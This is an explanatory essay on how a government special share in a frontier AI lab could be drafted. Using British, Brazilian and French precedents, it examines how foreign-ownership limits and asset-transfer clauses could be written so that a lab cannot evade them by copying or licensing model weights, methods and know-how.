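# Government vetoes over frontier AI labs: defining change of control and asset transfer so that they cannot be circumvented

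## What is a government special share, and what would it protect in a frontier AI lab?

A government special share, or golden share, is a single share in a company that lets a government veto certain acts of that company. It has almost no value as an investment, and in Britain it usually has a face value of one pound and carries no ordinary vote. The company's constitution (the articles of association in Britain, the certificate of incorporation in the United States) lists acts, such as a foreign takeover or the sale of a vital plant, that the company may not carry out without the holder's written consent. British ministers used special shares widely in the 1980s, when they sold state companies to private investors but still wanted a say over who owned the makers of warplanes and jet engines.

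Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government that feared such a lab might pass to a hostile or careless owner could take a special share in it. Whether that would work depends on the list of actions the share lets the government veto, and drafters wrote the existing lists for companies whose value lay in shares, land and machinery.

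### One share against all the others

A special share relies on ordinary company law, which lets a company divide its shares into classes with different rights. Holders of preference shares, for example, receive their dividends before other shareholders. Once a class has a right, the other shareholders cannot simply vote it away. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, they need the class's consent or must follow any procedure the articles set for such a change. Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, gives a class its own vote on charter amendments that would harm its special rights. If a class consists of one share, its holder alone decides whether the class consents.

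BAE Systems, the British arms maker, defines its special share in its articles as "The one Special Share of £1 in the share capital of the Company". The articles of the engine maker Rolls-Royce (2022) give the share its own section, straight after the one on share capital. British drafting commonly treats each act on the list as if it were a change to the rights of that one share, so selling a factory can require a minister's consent.

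Suppose a company has a billion ordinary shares and one special share held by a government minister, and its directors want to sell a shipyard to a foreign buyer. If the sale is on the list of decisions that the special share covers, the company needs the minister's written consent, even if every ordinary shareholder votes in favour. If it isn't on the list, the share gives the minister no say, however much the sale would harm the country, because it carries no general power to act in the national interest. The share also doesn't usually let the minister initiate decisions, such as a new investment or a change of chief executive.

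An ordinary minority stake gives its owner a small share of the shareholder vote and, at most sizes, no veto. Even a large stake can carry little power, as the US government's holding in the chipmaker Intel shows. In August 2025 the government bought 433 million Intel shares, 9.9% of the company, and became its largest single shareholder (Klaassen, *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, 2026). Much of the $8.9 billion came from grants that it already owed Intel under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Intel's statement, published in OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), describes a passive holding with no board seat and no governance or information rights. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board, "with limited exceptions". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of non-voting shares, but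 by Intel's account the shares do have votes.

So unless one of the exceptions applies, Intel's largest shareholder could not vote against the sale of Intel's best factory and would have no right to early notice of the plan. In December 2026 an opinion piece in Observer contrasted these terms with those of private-equity firms and restructuring lenders, which would rarely hand over money without information and consent rights.

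The Intel deal does contain one right that depends on a named event. According to CRN's *Intel's US Equity Deal*, the government has a five-year warrant (an option to buy new shares at a fixed price) for a further 5% of Intel at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. Intel could therefore sell 49% of the foundry, or license its manufacturing processes to another chipmaker while still owning 100%, without triggering the warrant. Even if the warrant were triggered, the government could buy cheap stock but could not stop the sale. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* noted that Intel's shares had roughly quintupled by June 2026, so using the warrant would now heavily dilute the other shareholders. That may well deter Intel from letting its ownership fall below 51%, but it doesn't deter Intel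 from selling a smaller stake or licensing its processes.

### What a lab has that is worth protecting

A shipbuilder's capability sits mostly in its yards, tools and workforce. A lab's capability, meaning whatever lets it build and run its models, has five main parts. Another party can obtain some of these while the lab still has them, but not others, and this difference matters a great deal when drafting a list of protected assets.

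| Part of capability | What it is | Can someone else have it while the lab keeps it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model | Yes, entirely. A copy works exactly as the original does |
| Training methods and code | The software and recipes that turn data and computing power into a model | Yes. Code copies like any other file, and a method can travel as a description |
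| Data | The text, images, human ratings and usage records that the lab trains on | Yes, though copyright and contracts may limit what the recipient may lawfully do |
| Staff know-how | What researchers and engineers can do, some of which nobody has written down | In part. A person works in one place at a time but can teach others, and the colleagues who stay keep what they know |
| Computing power | Chips, data centres and the electricity to run them | No. Two users cannot have the whole of a chip at the same moment, though its owner can rent out time on it |

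Weights are the extreme case. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model and retrain it for other purposes, including ones the lab forbids its customers.

A company that sells a factory no longer has it. The ordinary meaning of words such as "sell" and "dispose of" relies on this, and people drafting articles of association in the 1980s had little reason to spell it out. But a lab can give a foreign company a complete copy of its best model and still own everything it owned before, without its balance sheet shrinking or its shareholders changing. A clause about the loss of assets, read literally, may therefore not cover the transfer.

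Know-how poses a different problem. A company can own patents and documents but not what an engineer remembers, so it sells no asset when the engineer leaves. Computing power is the easiest part of a lab's capability to cover with a clause written for factories, since a data centre is a building full of machines. But labs rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, so those machines often aren't the lab's to sell.

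Weights alone would give a rival only the lab's current model, while methods and know-how, with data and chips to apply them to, would let it build the next one. Labs replace their leading models within months, so a list of protected assets that covered only the weights would soon be out of date. It is hard to say how the value divides between weights and methods, and the split probably varies from lab to lab, but the argument for including methods is at least as strong as the one for including weights.

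A special share binds the company, so it can at most govern transfers that the lab makes on purpose or allows to happen. It cannot stop a spy from stealing the weights, so security rules and criminal law have to deal with theft.

### The debate over government stakes in 2026

American politicians and executives began seriously debating public ownership of AI labs in June 2026, and nearly all of the debate has concerned ordinary equity. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half of the leading AI companies. In the same week, the news outlet NOTUS reported that officials were discussing government stakes with the labs, and President Trump confirmed it (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Deutscher traces part of this to OpenAI, which had suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper that spring. Under the plan then under discussion,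 OpenAI would donate shares and American households would receive some of the returns.

By July, OpenAI was in talks to give the government a 5% stake, worth nearly $43 billion at its $852 billion valuation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted rival developers to put the same share into a fund modeled on Alaska's oil-wealth dividend. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* adds that no other company had said whether it would join and that the fund would probably need an act of Congress. A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A source told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such talks with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

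Sanders's bill goes much further. According to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would transfer half the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others to a public fund, with voting shares and equal representation on each board. The government could then deadlock any decision that reached the shareholders or the board, which amounts to a veto that is not limited to a list of decisions. But it would share responsibility for all those decisions, most of which have nothing to do with security, and it still could not block a contract that managers could sign without asking the board.

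In November, Wu (2026) asked in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, published by the legal site Lawfare, which mechanisms redistribute AI's economic gains and which strengthen public oversight. The distinction sorts the proposals fairly well. Altman's 5% would bring in money but, on its own, almost no power to refuse anything, while a special share would bring in no money but would give the government power to refuse a few things. The two aims can also conflict. Axios pointed out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. A special share with no economic value would not create that conflict.

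Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, treats equity stakes, subsidies, allocation of computing power and national-security vetoes as steps toward nationalisation. He thinks a small non-voting government stake could give the labs some public legitimacy. He also notes reports that India may take a small stake in the AI company Sarvam in return for public support.

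Current and former Trump administration officials have opposed government ownership of AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, attacked the Sanders plan for government equity and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). On 16 September, an interviewer asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whether the government should own parts of the big AI companies, and he answered, "I hope not." BOL News reported that he did not want the administration to repeat the Intel and US Steel arrangements in AI.

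R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes the fullest argument. It holds that even a minority stake becomes a means of political control, and it offers three European cases. Germany kept a large holding in Deutsche Telekom after 1996 and lagged in broadband. French and German leaders fought over job cuts at Airbus after the A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule. In 2015 France temporarily raised its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%, at a cost of about $1.3 billion, and used the larger stake together with a law on double voting rights to defeat a board resolution.

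The Renault case is the strongest, because the French state plainly overrode the company on a question of votes. The telecoms case is weaker. R Street compares Germany with the competitive markets of Scandinavia, but the Norwegian state owns a majority of Telenor and the Swedish state is the largest owner of Telia, so state ownership cannot fully explain the difference. All three cases also concern ordinary shareholdings, which R Street calls golden shares. A minister who could refuse only a foreign takeover or a transfer of weights would have no formal power over jobs, prices or what a model tells its users, which is the danger R Street fears most. But a government can still trade its consent to one thing for a favour on another, and the more acts that need its consent, the more chances it has to do so. R Street's one example from a real special share, the Trump administration's use of its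 rights over US Steel to keep an Illinois plant open, suggests that the worry is reasonable.

### Whether any lab has issued one

As of December 2026, there is no public sign that a leading American lab has issued a special share to any government, or that a government has formally proposed one. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) quotes Trump's answer to TIME magazine about taking stakes in the two companies: "I might. Maybe I could do that." In the same interview he flatly rejected nationalising the labs, as TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump* reported. Neither remark concerned a veto over listed acts. This evidence does not cover China.

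This gap exists because governments have mostly obtained special shares when a company needed something from them. Britain owned its aerospace companies and could write special shares into their articles of association before selling them. The US government secured its share in US Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains. The leading American labs began as private organisations, and no foreign company has publicly bid for one. Britain had such an opportunity in 2014, when Google bought the London lab DeepMind, but the sale went through without a special share.

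One frontier lab already uses the legal mechanism behind a special share. Anthropic amended its charter to create a special class of stock, Class T, and gave all of it to a trust, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes. The five trustees have backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security and no financial interest in the company. The stock lets them elect a gradually increasing number of Anthropic's directors, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. Unlike a government special share, Class T is held by a private body and carries a right to elect directors, not to veto specified acts. But it shows that investors will fund a frontier lab whose charter gives real power to a class of stock they cannot buy.

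A government that wanted a special share in a lab could therefore have one drafted without inventing any new law. The hard part is deciding which acts should require the government's consent. If the list named only the two obvious ones, a foreign takeover of the lab and a sale of its model weights, the lab could still license the model to a foreign company, run it on another company's machines, put its researchers into a joint venture or lose them to a competitor. The lab's parent could change hands, or a rival could train a new model on the outputs of the lab's model. The drafters would need to work out which of these routes could move the lab's capability to someone else without involving a listed act.

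## How do existing special shares limit who may own the company?

BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce each have a "United Kingdom Control" article that guards against foreign takeover by limiting the votes any one foreigner may hold. The special share protects that article. If Rolls-Royce's shareholders voted to delete or weaken theirs, the vote would have no effect until the minister agreed in writing. The directors enforce the limit, so the minister doesn't approve share purchases one at a time.

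The directors of both companies can also relax the limit more quickly by making regulations, with the minister's approval, that suspend or modify the ownership article, for example to let in one particular investor. They cannot use regulations to lower the limit below 15% of the votes. A government that wanted a lower limit would need the shareholders to amend the articles, which takes three quarters of the votes cast, and foreign investors might hold enough votes to block the amendment.

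### Who counts as foreign

Article 54 of Rolls-Royce's articles limits the holdings of a "Foreign Person", a term that covers people, companies and governments:

- A Foreign Individual is anyone who lacks British citizenship or one of two related nationalities tied to Britain's present and former territories.
- A Foreign Corporation is any company, unless it has its incorporation, its principal place of business and its central management in the United Kingdom. The term also covers foreign governments and public bodies.
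- A Corporation under Foreign Control is a British company in which foreigners have enough directors and votes to meet a numerical test.

These definitions produce odd results. Someone with both British and Russian citizenship does not count as foreign, but a French engineer who has lived in Derby for thirty years does. The article's definition of the United Kingdom includes the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man, so a company registered and run in Jersey, a common home for international investment vehicles, counts as British.

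A foreign group can't avoid the limit by buying through a British subsidiary. Both companies define an "interest" in shares using the Financial Conduct Authority's rules on disclosing large shareholdings, which attribute a subsidiary's votes to the parent that controls it. The test for a Corporation under Foreign Control therefore matters most where foreigners together have a lot of influence over a British company but none of them controls it alone.

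### "And" or "or"

The test has two parts, worded almost identically at the two companies. The first is that at least a third of the investor's directors are foreign or are accustomed to following foreigners' instructions, and the second is that foreigners hold more than 30% of the votes at the investor's general meetings. Rolls-Royce joins the parts with "and", while BAE Systems (2025) joins them with "or". It isn't clear whether the drafters intended the difference.

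Suppose foreigners hold 45% of the votes in a British engineering company, but all its directors are British and none takes instructions from abroad. The company meets only one part of the test for a Foreign Person. Under Rolls-Royce's text that is not enough to make it a Foreign Person, so it could buy every share in Rolls-Royce. Under BAE's text one part is enough, so it could hold no more than 15% of BAE.

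| British investor | Rolls-Royce ("and") | BAE Systems ("or") |
|---|---|---|
| 45% foreign votes, no foreign directors | British, no limit | Foreign, 15% limit |
| 5% foreign votes, 4 of 12 directors foreign | British, no limit | Foreign, 15% limit |
| 45% foreign votes, 4 of 12 directors foreign | Foreign, 15% limit | Foreign, 15% limit |
| 30% foreign votes, 3 of 12 directors foreign | British, no limit | British, no limit |

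The gap in Rolls-Royce's text is wider than the 45% case suggests. Ten foreign investors could each own a tenth of a new Jersey company and appoint professional British directors. Foreigners would hold all of its votes, yet the company would still count as British unless a third of its directors were accustomed to following foreign instructions. That would be hard to show for a new company, because its directors would not have had time to establish such a habit.

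The "or" in BAE's definition has the opposite fault. In March 2002 foreigners held 44.6% of Rolls-Royce, so under the definition's present wording Rolls-Royce would probably have been a foreign-controlled company. An investor can also become foreign-controlled without doing anything. A British fund company with 16% of BAE would breach the limit as soon as foreigners held more than 30% of the fund company's own votes.

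For a lab, I expect the "or" to be safer, because wrongly treating an investor as domestic could let it buy the whole lab, while wrongly treating it as foreign would only require it to apply for an exemption, which the regulations described above could grant. Both texts also share a smaller weakness that a lab's drafters could fix. The 30% test depends on who "holds" an investor's shares, not on who has an interest in them, so foreigners who keep their shares in the name of a London nominee company might not be counted.

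### The 15% limit and the three investors

Rolls-Royce and BAE both limit a foreigner to about 15% of the votes. A holding of exactly 15% breaches the limit at Rolls-Royce but not at BAE. Rolls-Royce's *2026 Notice of AGM* (2026) puts the company's total at 8,428,862,980 votes, so one foreigner may hold about 1.26 billion shares. A foreigner who breaches either limit must sell the excess and cannot use the votes in the meantime. BAE's articles suspend those votes, while Rolls-Royce's give them to the chairman of the meeting, who may cast them as he or she sees fit.

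A foreigner breaches BAE's limit by holding more than 15% of either the votes that can ordinarily be cast at general meetings or the votes attached to all BAE shares. Using both measures prevents a large class of shares that rarely vote from increasing the total and so lowering the foreigner's percentage.

Three unconnected foreign investors could each buy 14.9% of Rolls-Royce without reaching the 15% limit in Article 54. The directors would have nothing to enforce, although the three would together hold 44.7% of the votes. If they happened to vote the same way, they would win any ordinary resolution, including the election of directors, at any turnout below 89.4%. Any two of them could block a change to the articles, and seven such investors could own every share.

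Unconnected investors often disagree, but if these three had an understanding about their votes, they might count as one holder. BAE's definition of an interest includes informal agreements for that reason. The special share also protects rules on directors' nationality, but foreign shareholders can elect British directors who agree with them.

### Why the limit on total foreign ownership went

Neither company's articles now limit total foreign ownership, though both once did. The cap was initially 15%, and the government agreed to raise it to 29.5% after discussions with the European Commission, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament. Both companies later asked for the cap to be removed because they believed it restricted their ability to compete in international markets (Hansard, 1997). The government instead agreed to raise it to 49.5% and add a 15% limit on any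 individual foreigner (Hansard, 1998).

Foreign ownership soon reached the higher cap. On 25 March 2002 foreigners owned 48.89% of BAE, and Gill, writing in Flight International, reported that BAE and Rolls-Royce both blamed frequent breaches for weak demand from American investors. Foreign investors have little reason to buy shares they may have to sell because other foreigners bought too many. On 26 March the trade secretary, Patricia Hewitt, agreed to remove the cap at both companies while keeping the individual limit, and Rolls-Royce's shares closed up 5%. BAE Systems' *Level of Foreign-held Shares* (2002) put the foreign total at 49.86% on 29 April, above the cap that was about to be removed.

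Hewitt told Parliament that the remaining provisions "ensure that neither company can fall under foreign control" (Hansard, 2002). That claim is fair only if control means one foreign owner, or a group acting together, running the company. The provisions do not guarantee that British investors hold most of the votes, as the old cap did, at least on paper.

The history suggests that fixed caps work poorly for companies whose shares trade every day. The 49.5% cap mostly restrained American funds that wanted a few shares each, and it treated them the same as a hostile state. The case against a total cap is weaker for a lab that has not yet listed, because such a lab has fewer large investors, knows most of them by name and can usually refuse to register a transfer of its shares. It could apply a total cap without the surprise breaches that BAE had. Once it listed, it would face the same problems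 as BAE and Rolls-Royce.

### Domestic buyers and shares without votes

No ownership limit stops a British citizen, or a British company that foreigners do not control, from buying all of either company. If a lab had the same articles, a domestic rival with poor security could take it over. So could a domestic fund manager investing mostly foreign money, provided that its own directors and votes passed the nationality test. A government that feared careless owners as much as foreign ones would have to cap every shareholder's stake, whatever their nationality.

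Shares that normally carry no vote leave a larger gap. Some foreign-held shares carry a vote only in specified circumstances, and until those circumstances arise, paragraph (h) of Rolls-Royce's Article 54 lets the directors, not the minister, decide whether to apply the limit to them. Rolls-Royce has about 21 billion such shares, called C shares, whose holders vote only on a proposal to wind up the company. One foreigner could own all of them without reaching the limit, unless the directors chose to count them. If the company called a vote on winding up, the C shares would start to count.

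BAE has a similar rule but defines shares more narrowly. Its article does not cover shares that can never vote at a general meeting, and the directors have no power to include them.

Some AI labs raise money by selling stock without votes. Suppose a lab's founders and staff own 600 million voting shares and the lab sells 400 million non-voting shares to a foreign state's investment fund. The fund would own 40% of the lab's value but have no votes, so a limit copied from BAE or Rolls-Royce would not apply to it. The lab might come to depend on the fund for its next round of money, which can give an investor influence even without votes.

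The fund's stock could suddenly start to count toward the limit later, because investors in young companies often hold stock that converts into voting shares when the company lists. Under Rolls-Royce's text, the fund's shares would count as soon as they carried votes, and the fund would have to sell more than 25% of the company to get back below 15%. A sale that large during a listing could sharply lower the share price, so the directors would have a strong reason to ask the government for a waiver. It would be better to decide how to treat the stock when the lab first sells it. The articles could apply the limit to a holder's share of the company's economic value as well as to its votes, or let the special shareholder decide when non-voting stock should count.

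### Babcock's dormant limit

The articles of Babcock (2021), a British defence contractor that has also run air services, list no special share and set no permanent limit on foreign ownership. Instead, the directors may impose a limit when they decide that they must protect the company's permissions to operate air services. The main ground is an "Intervening Act", in which a state or regulator refuses, suspends or restricts such a permission because of the nationality of the company's owners. The directors may also act if an Intervening Act is threatened or if the level of foreign ownership might lead to one.

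The directors can then cap the total number of foreign-held shares at whatever figure they think will satisfy the regulator. If foreign holdings exceed the cap, the directors normally act against the most recent buyers first. The cap applies to shares rather than votes, so non-voting stock would count towards it.

Under Babcock's articles, a British company that buys shares counts as foreign, as does the British government, but a German company does not. The articles protect permissions that depend on European aviation law, so they follow the regulator's nationality requirements, and their list of member states leaves out the United Kingdom.

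A dormant limit would avoid much of the trouble that BAE and Rolls-Royce had with their fixed cap, because ordinary foreign investors could buy freely until a problem arose. A lab has no air-service permission to lose, so its limit would need another trigger, such as a government's threat to withdraw a security clearance because of who owns the lab. The drafters would also have to decide who declares that the trigger has occurred. Babcock's directors have a good reason to act in time, because the company could lose its right to fly if they delay. A lab's directors might have more to lose by offending a large investor than by delaying, which is a reason to let the special shareholder make the declaration.

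## When does a sale of assets need the government's consent?

Limits on who may own a company do not stop it from selling its most important assets while its shareholders stay the same. For example, the government's special share in BAE Systems gives it no say over asset sales, so it could not use the share to stop the directors from selling the Barrow-in-Furness shipyard, where BAE builds Britain's nuclear submarines. It would have to rely on other laws, such as the National Security and Investment Act 2021. The special share in Rolls-Royce, which makes the submarines' reactors, does cover asset sales.

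### How Rolls-Royce's clause works

Under Article 18(c) of Rolls-Royce's articles, the directors need the minister's prior written consent to dispose of the whole or a material part of the assets of either the "Nuclear Business" or the group. They must also use their powers over subsidiaries to stop them from making such a disposal. The Nuclear Business covers the design, manufacture and sale of submarine reactors and their cores, along with related buying and support services. Its assets are those that the group employs "wholly or substantially" in that work, so a machine tool that makes reactor parts one week in four probably isn't among them.

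Working out whether a particular deal needs consent takes four steps:

1. **Is it a disposal?** The article doesn't fully define the word, and it is unclear whether a licence counts. Paragraph (e) extends it to cases where the group's percentage stake in a company it controls falls, for example because that company issues new shares to an outsider.
2. **Is the recipient outside the group?** Transfers to another member of the group are exempt. The group includes every firm that Rolls-Royce controls through ownership, even if outsiders own part of it, which may allow a two-step sale through a subsidiary.
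3. **Which other disposals count with it?** The directors must add up all disposals that belong to the same transaction or to connected ones, so splitting one sale into five contracts doesn't help.
4. **Is the total material?** It is if it reaches 25% on any one of three measures: the net asset value of what the company is selling, the price, or the average profit before tax and interest over the last three financial years. The article compares the first two with the net asset value of the Nuclear Business or the group, and the third with its average profit.

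A disposal is material "if (and only if)" it meets the 25% test, so the minister cannot object to a smaller one, however sensitive the equipment. Measuring the Nuclear Business separately makes the test much stricter than a group-wide test. For example, a reactor plant might account for 2% of the group's net assets but 40% of the Nuclear Business's.

The article has a special rule for sales that cause Rolls-Royce to lose control of a company. Suppose Rolls-Royce owns all of a company that accounts for 30% of the Nuclear Business's net assets, and it sells 51% of the shares. Those shares represent only 15.3% of the Nuclear Business's net assets, but because Rolls-Royce loses control, the article counts the full 30% and the sale needs consent.

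The article is more lenient about issuing new shares than about selling existing ones. Suppose the subsidiary accounts for 60% of the Nuclear Business. If Rolls-Royce sold 49% of its shares in the subsidiary, the sale would amount to 29.4% of the Nuclear Business and need consent. If the subsidiary instead issued new shares until the same buyer held 49%, the deal would not need consent, because paragraph (e) treats a share issue as material only when Rolls-Royce loses control.

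Unconnected sales are never added together. If Rolls-Royce made five unconnected sales over several years, each of just under a quarter of what was then left of the Nuclear Business, and spent the proceeds elsewhere, it would keep about 24% of the original business without needing consent for any of the sales.

The company's auditors determine all the figures if the minister asks them to, and they may adjust them as they think appropriate. This helps prevent misleading valuations. But Article 18 doesn't require the company to report a disposal it considers too small, so the minister may never know to ask.

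### The 25% test at a lab

Net asset value is what a company owns, as its accounts record it, minus what it owes. Accounts usually record a chip or a building at what the company paid for it, less depreciation. But American rules generally make companies count research and development spending as a cost in the year they spend it. International rules allow companies to record later-stage development spending as an asset under certain conditions. A lab that spent $2 billion training a model may therefore record little or no value for the weights in its accounts.

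A hypothetical lab has net assets of $40 billion, mostly data centres and cash from investors. It makes a modest profit and agrees to sell its newest model, which it has not yet released, for $8 billion. This example assumes that the sale counts as a disposal.

- On book value, the weights count for roughly 0%.
- On price, $8 billion is 20% of $40 billion.
- On profit, the model has earned nothing, so it counts for 0%.

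The lab doesn't need consent, because the price would have to reach $10 billion. If its net assets were $1 billion, a $250 million deal would need consent, because the price would be exactly 25% of net assets.

The difference between the two results has nothing to do with the model. If the smaller lab raised $39 billion, the price at which a sale needed consent would rise from $250 million to $10 billion once it published its next audited accounts. Raising money would therefore let a lab sell more without consent. Because the test uses the latest published accounts, it could also catch sales that are minor for the lab. A lab that had just raised the money but not yet published new accounts would still need consent to sell $250 million of office buildings.

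The profit measure goes wrong when a lab loses money, as many labs have. Suppose the lab lost $2 billion, $5 billion and $11 billion in its last three financial years, an average loss of $6 billion. An asset is material if its average profit is "not less than" a quarter of the lab's, which here is a loss of $1.5 billion. An asset with zero profit would therefore count as material.

| What the lab sells | Average yearly profit or loss | Needs consent on the profit measure? |
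|---|---|---|
| Office furniture | $0 | Yes |
| A small app that makes money | $50 million profit | Yes |
| An unreleased model, if its training costs are left out | $0 | Yes |
| The division that trains new models | $4 billion loss | No |

Read literally, this measure would require the lab to get a minister's permission to sell its chairs but not to sell the division that builds its models, though the division's sale might still need consent because of its price. The other two measures have the same problem if the lab owes more than it owns, because a quarter of a negative net asset value is also negative. A court would probably look for a more sensible reading, and the auditors could use their power to adjust the figures. But the auditors would then be deciding which parts of a lab matter to national security, with no guidance from the article.

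A drafter could avoid the negative numbers by choosing different measures. The articles of Royal Mail Holdings (2003), the parent company of Britain's postal service, also used a 25% threshold but applied it to gross assets, profit and turnover. Gross assets and turnover cannot fall below zero. But for the sale of a single asset, the gross-assets measure uses the asset's book value rather than its price. Under those articles, if a lab sold weights with no book value for $10 billion, the sale would count as 0% of its gross assets. If the model were unreleased, the sale would also count as 0% of turnover.

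A group-wide test would be weaker still for a lab that belongs to a very large company. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so even a very high price for one model could fall well short of a quarter of that. A drafter could copy the Nuclear Business approach and apply the test to the lab alone, if someone prepared separate accounts for it.

Lowering the threshold from 25% to 1% wouldn't solve the problem. The lab with $40 billion of net assets would then need consent for any sale of $400 million or more, including many ordinary property deals. Without consent, it could still give its best model to a research partner for free, exchange it for computing power to which the parties assigned a low value, or publish the weights. The harm a transfer could do depends on what the recipient gets and who the recipient is, and the government can learn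 little about either from the price. A financial test is worth keeping for sales of data centres or a large part of a lab's business, but it cannot protect weights or methods.

### Clauses that name what they protect

Other special shares avoid the valuation problem by naming the assets or activities that need consent. Two clauses of the special share in Royal Mail's 2003 articles, for example, protected assets regardless of their value. The share also covered matters such as directors' pay, perhaps because the government owned all of Royal Mail at the time.

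One of them covered any asset without which the group could not reasonably be expected to keep up the postal service required by law. Royal Mail needed consent to give up ownership of such an asset unless it kept exclusive use of it for the rest of its useful life, so it could sell a sorting office and lease it back on those terms without consent. This is a sensible way to protect the postal service, but it would do little to restrict a lab, which could sell a copy of its weights without interrupting its own service.

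The other clause named three trade marks: "The Post Office", "Royal Mail" and "Parcelforce Worldwide". In the main territories, essentially the developed countries, Royal Mail needed consent to sell or mortgage them, to grant an exclusive licence that stopped it from using them itself, or to let them lapse. The clause shows that a special share can protect an intangible asset by naming it, without a valuation.

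Royal Mail's articles also defined a "major transaction", which the company had to disclose but which didn't in itself need consent. If a purchase or sale reached 10% on any of the financial measures, the company had to announce it publicly within five business days of agreeing the terms, and show the minister a draft at least 24 hours before the announcement. A lab could usefully have a similar rule, with a lower threshold for telling the government about a deal than for needing its permission.

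The British defence research company QinetiQ is perhaps the closest comparison for a frontier AI lab, because it grew out of government laboratories. Its *Articles of Association* (2010) protect "Strategic Assets", which are assets that the company and the special shareholder have agreed in writing are strategically important. QinetiQ gives certain testing facilities as an example. The company needs the special shareholder's written consent to dispose of, destroy or close any part of a Strategic Asset, whatever its value.

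The veto over sales is limited, however, because the government might have to buy an asset to stop its sale. When QinetiQ wants to sell a Strategic Asset, it must first offer it to the government. If the government hasn't accepted within about 90 days, or somewhat longer if it asks for details or the terms change, the company may complete the sale it described without further consent under this clause. This would work badly for model weights. The government could buy a copy, but a foreign buyer would still get the model unless the lab also had to delete its own copies and cancel the foreign sale.

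QinetiQ's special shareholder can also veto any contract, transaction or activity that it considers contrary to Britain's defence or security interests. A government might want a similar clause for a lab because it leaves few gaps. But investors could not tell in advance which deals a minister would refuse, and the risk of the government trading its consent for favours would be greatest under a clause this broad.

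An asset joins QinetiQ's list only if the company agrees. This is manageable when the assets are test ranges that last for decades, but under the same rule a lab that trained a new leading model every few months could keep each one off its list by refusing.

Brazil's golden share in the aircraft maker Embraer comes closest to protecting know-how. Embraer's *By-Laws* let the government veto the creation of military programmes or changes to them, an end to the supply of spare parts for military aircraft, and "technological training of third parties in connection with military programs". The training veto has no financial threshold and applies even though Embraer keeps the knowledge it passes on, but it covers only military programmes. The same AI model can write marketing copy and help plan a cyberattack, so applying Embraer's clause to a lab would lead to disputes over whether each piece of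 training was military.

Embraer's list doesn't clearly cover the sale of a division, which a veto over a lab would most need to cover. The list includes a transfer of control of Embraer, but Embraer can sell a division and keep the same shareholders. In 2018 Boeing agreed to take 80% of Embraer's commercial aircraft business. In January 2019, according to ANBA's *Brazilian government clears Embraer Boeing deal*, President Jair Bolsonaro's government decided not to use its veto. Boeing later abandoned the deal. The government and the company evidently both treated the veto as available, but a determined seller might have contested it.

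France creates its version, the *action spécifique* ("specific share"), by decree. In a debate published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, one speaker said the decree can give the state rights that include control over some share purchases that take an investor past a set threshold, control over asset sales, and a non-voting board seat. The example was Nexter, which makes tanks and artillery. The Conseil d'État's *Fiche 15. Sociétés et participations publiques* (2026) explains that the 2014 ordinance on state shareholdings applies to a stake of any size and prevails over ordinary company law where they conflict. The state can choose different rights for each company, but the protection depends on how precisely the decree is worded. "Asset sales" in a decree would raise the same doubts about copies as "disposal" does in a British company's articles.

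The clauses also differ in what happens when the government doesn't reply.

| Special share | What needs consent | Minimum size | If the government stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce | Disposal of a material part of the submarine reactor business or the group | 25% | The company cannot proceed |
| Royal Mail Holdings | Large transactions, assets essential to the postal service, three trade marks | 25% for large transactions, none for the rest | Consent follows after ten business days |
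| QinetiQ | Disposal, destruction or closure of an agreed Strategic Asset | None | The company may complete a sale after about 90 days |
| Embraer | Changes to military programmes, training outsiders for them, ending spare parts | None | The board may confirm its decision after 30 days |

### A list for a lab

A lab's articles could combine the best parts of these clauses and avoid the word "disposal". In plain words, the rule might read as follows.

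*The lab may not let anyone outside it have a protected item, or any part of one, without the special shareholder's prior written consent. It makes no difference whether the lab sells the item, gives it away, exchanges it, publishes it or pledges it for a loan, how much it is worth, or whether the lab keeps a copy.*

The protected items would be:

- the weights of any model that took more than an agreed amount of computing power to train, and of any model made from it, whether or not the lab has released it;
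- the unpublished code, methods and research results that the lab used to train such a model;
- data that the lab created or paid for in order to train such a model, such as human ratings of its answers;
- teaching that would help an outsider to train such a model;
- chips and data centres, if the lab would lose more than a quarter of its computing power within 12 months;
- anything else that the special shareholder adds by written notice, after hearing the lab's views.

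The rule on teaching adapts Embraer's clause but drops the reference to military programmes. The rule on chips keeps a numerical test, which makes sense there, but measures computing power instead of money and adds up losses over 12 months, as Royal Mail's articles did. The special shareholder can add items without the lab's agreement, unlike at QinetiQ. The computing-power threshold is the weakest part, because labs can build equally capable models with less computing power as training methods improve. The special shareholder would need to lower the threshold from time to time.

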